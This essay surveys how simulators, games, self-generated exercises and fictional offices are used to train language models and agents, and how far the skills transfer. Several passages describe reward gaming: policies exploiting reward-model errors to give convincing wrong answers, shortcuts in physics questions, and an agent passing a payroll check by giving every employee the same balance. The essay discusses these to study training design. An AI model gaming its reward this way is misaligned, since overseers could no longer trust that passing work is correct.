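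Requiring only that the best achievable score be the same in the simulator and in reality is too weak a test. Dann and colleagues note that the policies that achieve this score could be entirely different in the two, so a simulator might pass and still produce the wrong behaviour. They recommend checking accuracy one step at a time, with most weight on the states that would be visited by good policies or by policies that search for flaws.

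### When a small error matters under feedback

Nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be, according to Ben Recht, who writes on machine learning and control. In *Reticulating Splines*, a set of notes on his graduate seminar, he mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of a car's motion did just as well as a more accurate one. Complicated systems often look simple to someone who can observe and influence only a few things about them. A gas has countless molecules, for example, but looks simple to someone with only a thermometer and a piston. But Recht also notes that two systems that behave almost identically can behave completely differently once a controller starts reacting to them.

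A textbook example by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, which JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* reproduces, has both halves of this in it. Think of three motors, with speed $y$ and input $u$. The plain motor obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 100u.$$

With a constant input of 1, the plain motor's speed rises to 100 and stays there. The runaway motor's equation has $+y$ in place of $-y$, and with the same input its speed grows without limit. The lagging motor is like the plain one, except that its response passes through two short lags of 0.025 seconds each. With a constant input, the lagging and plain motors would be hard to tell apart from a few noisy measurements.

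With feedback, a controller sets the input to the difference between the target speed of 1 and the current speed, $u = 1 - y$. The plain motor then obeys $dy/dt = 100 - 101y$ and settles at a speed of 0.99. The runaway motor obeys $dy/dt = 100 - 99y$ and settles at 1.01, so two motors that behaved in opposite ways without feedback now behave almost the same. The lagging motor, which behaved much like the plain one without feedback, becomes unstable. Its controller reacts to a speed that is slightly out of date, so each correction arrives late and overshoots, and the swings in speed keep growing.

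A gentler controller would have avoided this. JuliaControl notes that the lagging motor behaves well with a feedback strength of 0.2 instead of 1, and a standard stability calculation puts the limit at about 0.84. But in a simulator of the plain motor, stronger feedback always brings the speed closer to the target, and sooner. If the reward is for speed and precision, training can push the strength past 0.84, to a value where the real, lagging motor oscillates out of control. The lag is nearly invisible in the recordings, but leaving it out of the simulator can make the controller fail on the real motor, because training optimised the controller for a motor without lag.

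Engineers have better ways to compare models than looking at their responses. One is the ν-gap, a measure from 0 to 1 designed for systems under feedback. The ν-gap between the plain motor and the runaway one is 0.02, while between the plain motor and the lagging one it is 0.89. But calculating it requires a good formula for the real system, and the difficulty is usually that the engineer doesn't have one.

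In Theory of Computing Report's *Small World Models* (2026), another of his seminar notes, Recht guesses that Åström's example probably doesn't signal widespread trouble for small robotics projects, though he considers complex aerospace systems a different matter. He advises modelling the disturbances that the machine will actually meet, along with any delay and noise between a command and its effect. Following this advice would have caught the lagging motor. He adds that every robotics student he has spoken to reports large gains from time spent measuring the real robot.

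Knowing what to measure is harder. "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places," Recht writes, and he thinks it is usually impossible to identify those places in advance. Testing one error at a time doesn't reliably find them. Control theorists have shown that a system with many inputs and outputs can look stable when each error is varied separately and still fail under a particular combination of errors. Domain randomisation helps with the errors that engineers thought to vary, and recordings of a running robot are often consistent with several explanations.

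According to Recht, engineers in practice train a policy in the simulator, try it on the real machine, see what goes wrong, add code to the simulator to account for it, and train again. He says this drives older control theorists mad but has worked well so far. It works best where failures do little damage and appear quickly. If a box slides 10 centimetres too far, engineers can notice the friction error on the first afternoon, whereas a grip that fails once in 200 seconds could easily hold throughout a short demonstration.

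## Why general reasoning is harder to practise than a game

If engineers set the wrong friction for a simulated table, they can measure the real table and correct the number. There is no comparable measurement for general reasoning. A chess program only has to play the game it practised, but a system that reasons in general has to succeed on problems unlike those it practised. A student who has done a hundred pulley exercises shows a little of this ability by solving a problem about a rocket, and much more by finding the flaw in a business plan.

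### The argument and its premises

The case against practising general reasoning in a simulator rests on four premises.

1. *Reward.* Training produces whatever earns reward on the practised tasks, whether or not the designers had it in mind.
2. *Coverage.* No set of practice tasks covers the problems that matter.
3. *Verifiers.* Many of those problems have no verifier, so nobody can turn them into practice tasks with a reliable reward.
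4. *Transfer.* Skill gained on one task need not carry over to another.

Suppose a network practises adding pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. It could memorise all 10,000 answers, or it could learn to add digit by digit and carry. Only the second method also works for larger numbers, such as 4,817 + 2,666. But both methods get full reward on every exercise, so which one the network learns depends on its design and on what it learned before.

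The example also shows why transfer matters. A pupil who has learned to carry can do any sum, though nobody could list them all. If reasoning skills transferred that well, it would matter little that practice leaves out most real problems, or that many of them have no verifier. But each kind of problem needs its own environment if skills transfer poorly.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, Richard Ngo proposed two hypotheses about how often training leads to general skill. He pictured training as a walk downhill on a landscape. Each point is a possible setting of a network's parameters, its height is the network's error on the training tasks, and the training algorithm takes small steps towards lower ground. On the easy-paths hypothesis, there are many environments where generally intelligent networks lie much lower than narrow ones and an ordinary downhill walk reaches them. On the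 hard-paths hypothesis, these two conditions rarely hold together, and most walks end in a hollow where the network has only narrow skills. Even if an AGI would be the best possible player of some game, training on that game might never find one.

Ngo's main evidence was the history of game-playing programs. The programs that mastered chess, Go and the video game StarCraft were good at nothing else, even though chess once looked like a hallmark of intelligence. He concluded that networks become very good at exactly what the feedback rewards, and that nobody has a principled method for rewarding them for learning a task in a way that generalises.

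This evidence is weaker than it looks for today's language models. A network that has only ever received board positions can't even read a question about anything else, so it was bound to fail outside chess whatever it had learned. The behaviour of game-playing systems on slightly altered games is more telling. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises a paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, reports that a change of colours or positions on the screen can be enough to ruin a trained player. (It also says that language models do badly at unfamiliar games, a judgement that newer models have put in doubt and that the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests directly.)

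Humans evolved general intelligence in an environment nobody designed to produce it, which is the obvious objection to hard paths. Ngo replied that only creatures with general intelligence ask where it came from, so they will always find that their own environment was sufficient, even if such environments are extremely rare. This observer selection effect removes a reason to believe in easy paths. To avoid the effect, he imagined giving other species as many neurons as humans have, with no extra energy use or weight, and leaving their bodies as they are. He expected that most would still not do advanced mathematics after a hundred million years, because they lack hands that can use complex tools, or groups in which language is useful. But that is a guess about an experiment nobody can run, so it gives little reason to believe in hard paths. Ngo also admitted that observer selection affects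 even this case, since whatever helped humans probably helped their relatives too.

In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that environments were not the bottleneck. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a correct simulator, he argued. Researchers still had plenty of Atari games that no single system could master, and collecting the text had not been the hard part of building GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Ngo conceded that environments were probably not holding the field back at that moment, but he was writing about the coming decades. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the computing power.

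GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, yet it could attempt a wide range of tasks, and this influenced several people in the discussion. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that hard paths were a central reason he expected AGI later than many researchers did, but that GPT-3 had made him more hopeful about designing a suitable environment and had shortened his forecast. Ngo endorsed the summary and agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against the importance of environments. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, went further and thought that GPT-3 lacked the right architecture, not the right environment. Ngo disagreed. He considered a model that wrote fluently but arguably could not reason to be the same kind of evidence as a program that won at Go but could not reason, though much weaker.

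Six years later, the market for environments looks more like Ngo's forecast than Gwern's description of 2020. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who runs this part of the business at the data company Scale AI, says reinforcement learning makes up more than half of Scale's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells environments, so Rane has an interest in the trend. He was less positive about transfer, saying that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". Laboratories would have less reason to pay for so many costly replicas of offices and websites if practice in a few of them carried over to the rest.

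### From a physics engine to the Physics Olympiad

Since GPT-3, experiments on transfer have usually taken a language model already trained on a large amount of text, trained it further on one narrow kind of task, and tested it on another. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions from a physics engine. A program assembles random scenes from parts such as blocks and pulleys, simulates them, and turns the results into questions, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. The model is rewarded for an answer within 5% of the simulated value. The researchers trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters ("3B" to "32B"), each on about 6,400 of these questions. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-30B, for half as many steps.

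The test was 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The 3B model rose from 5.7% to 13.2%, the 32B model from 19.8% to 25.2%, and Qwen3-30B from 35.6% to 40.0%. The 32B model's gain of 5.4 points is equivalent to about four problems. All five models improved by 4.3 to 7.5 points, slightly less than the 5 to 10 points given in the paper's abstract. Gains on other tests ranged from 17.9 points on a set of Indian entrance-exam questions, which closely resemble the simulated scenes, to 1.7 points on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

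The 3B model did better after training on simulated physics (13.2%) than after reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems (10.0%), but the advantage disappears at 32B. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare their 40.0% with 24.7% and 25.5% for two models trained on mathematics, although the 40.0% comes from the stronger Qwen3-30B. Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point for both mathematics models, reached 25.2% after training on simulated physics, so it could apparently have gained as much from mathematics.

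In about 15% of the generated questions, a model could ignore part of the scene and still get the right number, for instance by treating a block and the movable wedge it slides on as a single object. In a control that kept these questions, the 3B model scored 7.1% on the olympiad problems, compared with 13.2% when they were filtered out. The simulator's physics was the same in both cases, but training on the unfiltered questions also rewarded bad reasoning.

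Some of the transfer went beyond what the simulator could represent. One exam problem concerns a rocket leaving a planet near a star, and the simulator had no parts to build such a scene. The 32B model failed the problem in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards. This is one hand-picked problem, and it is still mechanics, but a model that had only memorised pulley scenes would not have improved on it.

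### Self-play and self-made tasks

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics. Mathematics is much further from tic-tac-toe than olympiad mechanics is from a physics engine, but a 4B model's average score still rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

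The paper "SPIRAL" argues that habits of thought learned in games carry over to mathematics. By late training, the model used case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games examined and 71% of its mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Another language model classified the reasoning. Training collapsed when the model played against random opponents, and fixed opponents brought smaller gains than self-play.

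Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write its own exercises. It proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then sees part of this record and has to supply the rest: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. Python checks the answer. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the model earns a separate reward for proposing the exercise:

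$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves once in four attempts scores 0.75, while an impossible or trivial one scores zero. This keeps the difficulty near the limit of the model's ability, as a well-matched opponent does in chess.

| Practice | Starting model | Tested on | Before | After |
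|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three games (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 benchmarks | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Own programs (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 maths benchmarks | 27.5% | 38.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | | 20.2% | 43.0% |
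| | Llama-3.1-8B | | 3.4% | 6.8% |

Zhao and colleagues' two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 points for six models trained on programming exercises that people had collected. The difference is partly due to where the models started. Four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions and which scored 37.0% on the same mathematics. The other two started from the same Coder model that Zhao and colleagues improved by 15.2 points, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. The 15.2-point gain is still much larger, but Zhao and colleagues' final scores of 38.4% and 39.1% are barely above the Instruct model's.

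The results for the games are similar. *Base models*, which have only learned to continue text, made large gains, while the instruction-tuned model and the model already trained to reason improved by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Before training, the 4B base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player who moved at random (24.5%), probably because it failed to state legal moves. Some of what it learned from the games may therefore have been how to finish a line of thought and give a usable answer, which would raise its score on almost any test.

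### Better reasoning or better-presented answers

Experiments with useless rewards support that suspicion. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which researchers trained models with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. Random rewards noticeably raised the mathematics score of one Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but left a Llama model's score unchanged or lowered it. The paper attributes the gain to contamination, meaning that the Qwen model's training text included test problems, and adds that the usual test probably underestimates the model's starting ability. A gain that appears only in Qwen models is therefore poor evidence that they learned anything from the practice.

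*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain comes from the way answers are presented. Benchmark software usually finds a model's answer by searching its text, often for the box mathematicians use to mark a final result. When asked a multiple-choice science question, a base model wrote "The correct answer is B", while the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics put B in a box. Software that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. When four programs scored the same answers to 500 such questions, two that read only boxes reported a gain of 30.6 points from training, a third reported a gain of 1.0, and a fourth reported a loss of 1.8.

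Across four pairs of 7B models, each compared before and after mathematics training, the average reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the answers with one program that accepts both answer styles, the gain fell to 4.0 points, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. Scoring with independent language models gave a share of 77%. The result depends on the software used, and Lyu did not reproduce any published score. It may also depend on model size or training recipe, since format explained only about 2% of the gain in one 32B pair, with a wide margin of error. Still, many of the studies that made transfer look easy used models of about 7B.

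Lyu also summarises other work on how far such training generalises. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits stay largely within the domains in the training data. Huan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning transfers better than training on worked examples. The two findings are compatible, because one method can transfer better than another and still transfer less than people hoped.

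In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained one copy of a 4B model on 100 games drawn as text, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, all with the same settings. They then tested the three copies and the untrained model on 3,100 new puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, graphs and geometry. The untrained model scored 56.0%, compared with 59.0% after training on programming, 62.3% after mathematics and 63.5% after games. The difference between games and mathematics is small but probably real (the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points). All three copies had a chance to learn how to present an answer, so presentation is a less likely explanation for the differences between them. But a hundred problems is very little mathematics, Reasoning Gym's puzzles are fairly similar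 to games, and the changes on competition mathematics and real software repairs were inconclusive.

A sceptic can grant all these gains and still hold that training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. One way to test this is to allow many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

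Raising $p$ from 10% to 60% multiplies the single-attempt score by six but increases pass@32 only from 97% to nearly 100%. Yue and colleagues (2025), also in Lyu's summary, found that base models overtake their trained versions when $k$ is large, as the sceptic would expect. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) has a result that is harder to explain this way. After its initial training, a 7B model was trained only on logic puzzles, and its pass@32 on a set of very hard olympiad problems rose from 16% to 36%. However, the puzzle training began with worked solutions, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain.

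### Problems without a verifier

In these experiments, a physics engine, the rules of a game or the Python interpreter automatically determined whether each practice attempt had succeeded. Much of what people mean by good reasoning has no such automatic test.

A task can lack a verifier for different reasons. A city that redraws its bus routes learns only after a year or two whether the plan was good, and never learns how a rejected plan would have done. A proposed catalyst has to be tested in a laboratory. There is no answer key for a historian's explanation of a revolution, so readers can only judge how convincing it is. Faster computers would not supply a reward in any of these cases.

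The usual substitute for a game's score is a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they would prefer. It can score any text quickly, but it only estimates quality. A policy trained against it can learn to exploit its errors, as it can in an inaccurate physics simulator. It may learn to give convincing but wrong answers if the reward model scores them as highly as correct ones.

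*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the choice of which prompts a model practises on from the choice of what scores its answers. Most training recipes make these choices together. Neither made much difference to results in mathematics and programming. Practice on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics prompts scored by a verifier. Both choices mattered for open-ended tasks, where gains with a reward model grew as the prompts became more open-ended, while gains with a verifier levelled off whatever the prompts were.

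Transfer was therefore weakest from problems that a program can check to problems that it can't, which is where developers most need it. The experiments covered only single answers without extended reasoning, so the results might differ for long agentic tasks. Judges with learned preferences scored the open-ended tasks, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to preferences that the judges and the reward models share.

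Dwarkesh Patel's argument about AI research partly avoids this obstacle, because it only requires checkable research to produce better learning methods, not to improve a system's judgement about bus routes directly. But somebody has to measure that judgement to find out whether a new method improves it, so Cindy Wu's objection about metrics still applies.

### Which premises still hold

The results support the premise about reward, since models learned to ignore half of a physics scene, or to put answers in boxes, when this was rewarded. Careful filtering of the questions nearly doubled one model's olympiad score, which suggests a remedy. Filtering takes effort and someone who can recognise shortcuts, but it does not require a list of every problem in the world.

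It is still true that no list of tasks covers the problems that matter, but this is less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, because language models acquire breadth from text before they practise anything. Gwern and Byrnes were right that models could gain this breadth without a better environment. Ngo was also right that text prediction would not be enough, since laboratories now spend heavily on tasks and scoring.

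Skill need not transfer between subjects, but it sometimes does when their answers can be checked, contrary to the stronger premise, often held by sceptics, that it does not transfer. The gain is usually a few points after allowing for presentation and weak starting models. These experiments used models of 32B parameters or fewer, and there is little evidence on how size affects transfer. Zhao and colleagues' gains grew with model size from 3B to 14B, while the olympiad gains were largest for the smallest model. Neither trend can be confidently extrapolated to the much larger systems that leading laboratories train.

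The shortage of verifiers is now the most serious of the four problems. Reward models reduce it but don't remove it, and the best direct evidence suggests that practice with a verifier soon stops improving a model's open-ended work. It is therefore still correct that no simulator exists for general reasoning, but this matters much less in mathematics, where answers are easier to check, than in city planning.

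## Simulated software and workplaces

Much office work is harder to simulate than mathematics but easier than city planning. It takes place in software, which a computer can reproduce, but it also depends on customers, colleagues and events outside the office. Companies now build entire fictional businesses where *agents*, AI systems that use software to carry out tasks, can practise this work.

### How to build a fictional office

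The technology company Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep to train agents, according to WOWO, an American radio station that summarised an article in The Atlantic. The fictional company has financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes and office gossip. Its imaginary employees have salaries and personal lives, and they burn out and rarely take time off even though the company promotes rest.

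An environment like this needs cloned applications, invented records and messages, a task, a verifier and a reset. Suppose an agent has to correct the holiday allowance of an employee called Dana. Engineers can't run thousands of agents on a real payroll service, so they write a clone with similar screens and a database behind it. Writers fill the database and the inboxes. If an email mentions that Dana took three days off in May, the calendar and the payslips have to agree with it, or disagree for a reason that the agent could discover. The task may be a single message from Dana's manager asking the agent to fix the balance. After the attempt, the verifier checks that the database gives Dana 14 days and that nobody else's balance has changed. Without the second check, an agent that gave everyone 14 days would pass. The reset restores a saved copy of the database so that the next attempt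 starts from the same state.

Simulating professional work requires many documents. WOWO describes a simulated lawsuit over a death at an assisted-living home, with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. Companies hire former lawyers, investment bankers and consultants to write such cases. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by the AI training data vendor Surge AI, has 1,789 files in 50 environments, or about 36 per environment. Some of the records conflict, and the clients' instructions are incomplete.

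These tasks are also harder to score. In one of Surge's cases, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. Comparing two databases can't catch an omission like this. A tax expert has to specify in advance that a good answer includes the deadline, and then a person or a language model has to check for it.

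*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), describes hand-built environments as resource-intensive and limited in the situations they cover. Reliable prices are scarce. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, puts the laboratories' spending on environments in the "billions of dollars" but names no source. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on a start-up that builds simulated workplaces, but the amount it raised is little help in estimating the cost of one office.

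Freelance prices give a rough idea of what reference solutions cost. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) collected 240 real projects and the work professionals delivered for them. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median cost was only $200. At the average price, a thousand reference solutions would cost about $630,000, not including the cost of cloning applications and writing verifiers.

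### Why agents need identical copies

Computer use, the operation of ordinary applications and websites, has improved much more slowly than programming and mathematics. Patel finds this strange because it is easy to check whether an agent has, for example, ordered the right item from the online marketplace Etsy. He thinks progress is slower because a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. Agents must be able to reset it and run it many times in parallel, as they can with chess, on identical copies that always respond to the same action in the same way. Programming tasks meet this condition, but a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

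A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, helps explain why the copies should be identical. As Li and colleagues describe it, the policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, attempt $i$ receives the score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. A negative score makes the actions in that attempt less likely.

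If the eight agents were shopping on a real website and the first two bought the last two items in stock, the other six would fail whatever they did, and training would discourage actions that may have been good. Such accidents would average out over enough attempts, but a real shop won't allow that many.

People don't need a thousand tries to learn how to use an online shop. Patel argues that today's models do because they learn so little from each training example, by his estimate a millionth of what a person would. The need for identical copies is therefore a limitation of current training methods, and a better learner could manage with fewer. Until such a learner exists, he expects slow progress on tasks that have to be attempted in the real world. Nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company thousands of times to find out which decision determined the result, and the result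 may take years.

Patel's explanation for computer use is plausible, but he also names two other causes. Models see much less high-quality material that combines text and images in their early training, and video quickly fills the *context window*, the amount of material a model can consider at once. Any of the three could make progress slow, so the slowness alone doesn't show which matters most. Patel predicts that progress will speed up once good clones become cheap, and seeing whether it does would be a better test. He doesn't regard computer use as a permanent limit, because he thinks it may soon be solved.

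### Language models in place of software

Developers can use a language model to simulate an application instead of writing a clone of it. When the agent clicks a button or calls a tool, the model generates the response. This could work for almost any application without new code, if the model keeps track of what each action changes.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict what an application will do, using small Python applications such as one for managing investment funds. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received an application's stored data, an action and the code that carries it out. They had to predict the application's reply and every change to the data. The correct answers came from running the code. The main test had 400 actions from 167 applications, and a larger one had 100 actions for each number of data changes from 0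 to 12.

| Changes to the stored data | Actions with the resulting data exactly right (range across seven models) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The near-perfect results for zero changes aren't very impressive, because a program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% on those actions. It would score 25% on the main test, where a quarter of the actions changed nothing. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% on that test, and between 39.0% and 43.5% with extended reasoning. The partial recovery at seven changes comes mostly from repetitive actions, such as blocking a run of dates in a booking calendar, where a model only has to continue a pattern.

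Models often replaced the application's rules with rules that sounded sensible. In one case, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings, and the real program accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid. In another case, DeepSeek refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the data it had been given listed the task as in progress.

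Other failures were unavoidable. For example, one login service stores the time at which a user enters a code, which no model can work out from the program's text. Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so the whole prediction counted as a failure. Values like this appeared in 23 to 28% of the failures that involved three or more changes. An error of 34 seconds would rarely affect an agent, so the test makes the models look somewhat worse as simulators than they would be.

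The most worrying errors are the ones the agent can't see. For four of the seven models, the reply was exactly right in at least half of the failures with three or more changes. At Cirrus Sleep, the agent would read that Dana's allowance had been corrected while the simulated database still held the old number. A verifier that checks the database would withhold the reward from an agent that had done everything right, and a verifier that reads only the reply would miss the error.

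The test gave the models a correct starting point for each action, but in a real rollout their mistakes would accumulate. The highest accuracy for a single change on the main test was 72%. At that rate, if errors were independent, the data would still be correct after five actions only 19% of the time.

EnvSimBench did not train agents in these simulated applications and then test them on real software, which would be the decisive experiment. An inaccurate simulator can still teach a useful skill if its errors don't affect the task, as with the robot that pushed the box slowly. But the test also made the models' task easier by showing them the code, which could simply be run instead. For office software, having a language model write the program once and a computer run it therefore makes more sense. A model that simulates the program's behaviour itself would be more useful where nobody can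 write down the rules.

Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 recorded actions. It scored 45.3% on the main test, slightly better than any of the seven large models. When they used it in place of larger models in a system that generates new environments, the number of environments that passed a quality check rose from 191 to 204, and they report that costs fell by over 90%. However, the quality check resembled the small model's training data, which may have favoured it, and an environment that passes the check would not necessarily improve an agent.

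### Does office work have a sim-to-real gap?

In an essay published in Understanding AI on 5 November 2026, Timothy B. Lee argues that clerical work has a sim-to-real gap even though most of it happens on a computer. Almost every white-collar profession, he argues, involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate. He thinks this helps explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics much more than law or architecture. For the same reason, he doubts that agents will overrun finance or social work in 2027 as they overran software engineering in 2026.

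The best evidence against Lee comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in fields such as real estate and mechanical engineering. A model receives a document describing a task and has to produce another document, such as a list of likely typing errors in a spreadsheet of purchase orders. The best score was 47.6% when OpenAI released the test in 2025, and a year later the best models scored more than 85%. Lee accepts that this is significant progress but doesn't think agents are ready to take over these professions, because producing a document on request leaves out much of the work's contact with people and the outside world.

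According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting every detail the model needs into the prompt, when finding those details is a large part of most jobs. In SemiAnalysis's own test, GDPx, agents work in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. One task concerns the purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the relevant facts are scattered among about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

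The 85% and 12% figures both come from artificial tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. GDPx's tasks are longer and harder by design, and safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. The comparison does suggest that agents struggle to find out what a task requires, even when the simulator contains all the information. Better simulated offices could give them practice at this, so the problem is a weaker objection to simulation than Lee's.

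Tests with real work give mixed results. Researchers at UC Berkeley found that agents could complete only about one in four assignments from working professionals (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score averages over a list of requirements, so it doesn't mean that the models finished 65% of the jobs to a usable standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so the leading score may already be higher.

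Tests of real work can also leave out the parts of a job that Lee considers hardest to simulate. Scale AI excluded freelance projects that required direct contact with clients or a long wait to judge the result. A language model can play the client in a training environment, but only as well as it imitates people.

Some of the differences between a simulated office and a real one are much easier to fix. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether they affect what the agent observes, what it can do, how the software responds or what earns reward. Real users make typing errors, real services time out, and some tools charge fees that a simulator ignores. In one set of tests the paper cites, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of its tool calls when the request was in English and 28.5% when it was in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose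 from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a field in Chinese where the software required English.

Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend domain randomisation for such problems, which means adding variations such as misspelt requests, confusingly similar tools and random delays to the simulation. This is sensible for software, where engineers can list many of the likely faults. It helps less with human behaviour that is hard to anticipate, such as a client changing her mind after talking to a relative.

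### Whether agents can build the offices themselves

Clones are expensive because people write them. Patel expects that once agents program well enough, they will copy applications with extremely high fidelity, and computer use will then improve quickly. Rebuilding a complex application from scratch is also good programming practice for the agents. Coding agents have improved so fast that his argument is a strong reply to the claim that faithful simulators are expensive, at least for software.

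This reply is weaker for the rest of the office. An agent can check a cloned web shop by trying the same actions in the original, but the gossip at Cirrus Sleep has no original. Li and colleagues note that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly but have studied its fidelity much less. The verifier can also be wrong. If one model writes both the task and the scoring code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the agent will earn full reward for the wrong work.

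The more ambitious reply is that agents don't need a copy of every office. According to Patel, the laboratories' big bet is that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will teach general skills, such as making progress for weeks on a vague assignment despite mistakes. An agent with these skills could learn a particular job once deployed, by reading the company's files and seeing what worked. Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become productive, and optimists hope that a long enough context window could hold the equivalent of that experience.

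Patel doubts that the skills will transfer so well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It is weak evidence, because a long context and a long project are different things. The small gains in the reasoning experiments don't settle the question either, since those experiments used much smaller models and far fewer environments.

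A direct test would train an agent only in fictional companies and then test it at a real one. Hong and colleagues tested models at a real company, but those models had learned from many other sources, so the 65% score can't show how much practice in simulated offices contributed.

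## The cost of simulating the physical world

Isaac King, the reader whom Timothy B. Lee quoted in his older essay for Understanding AI, believed that physics could do for real-world skills what the rules of chess had done for AlphaZero. In his view, the real world differs from chess only in offering far more possible moves. King was right that the rules are short. Leaving gravity aside, the motion of water follows from two equations:

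$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

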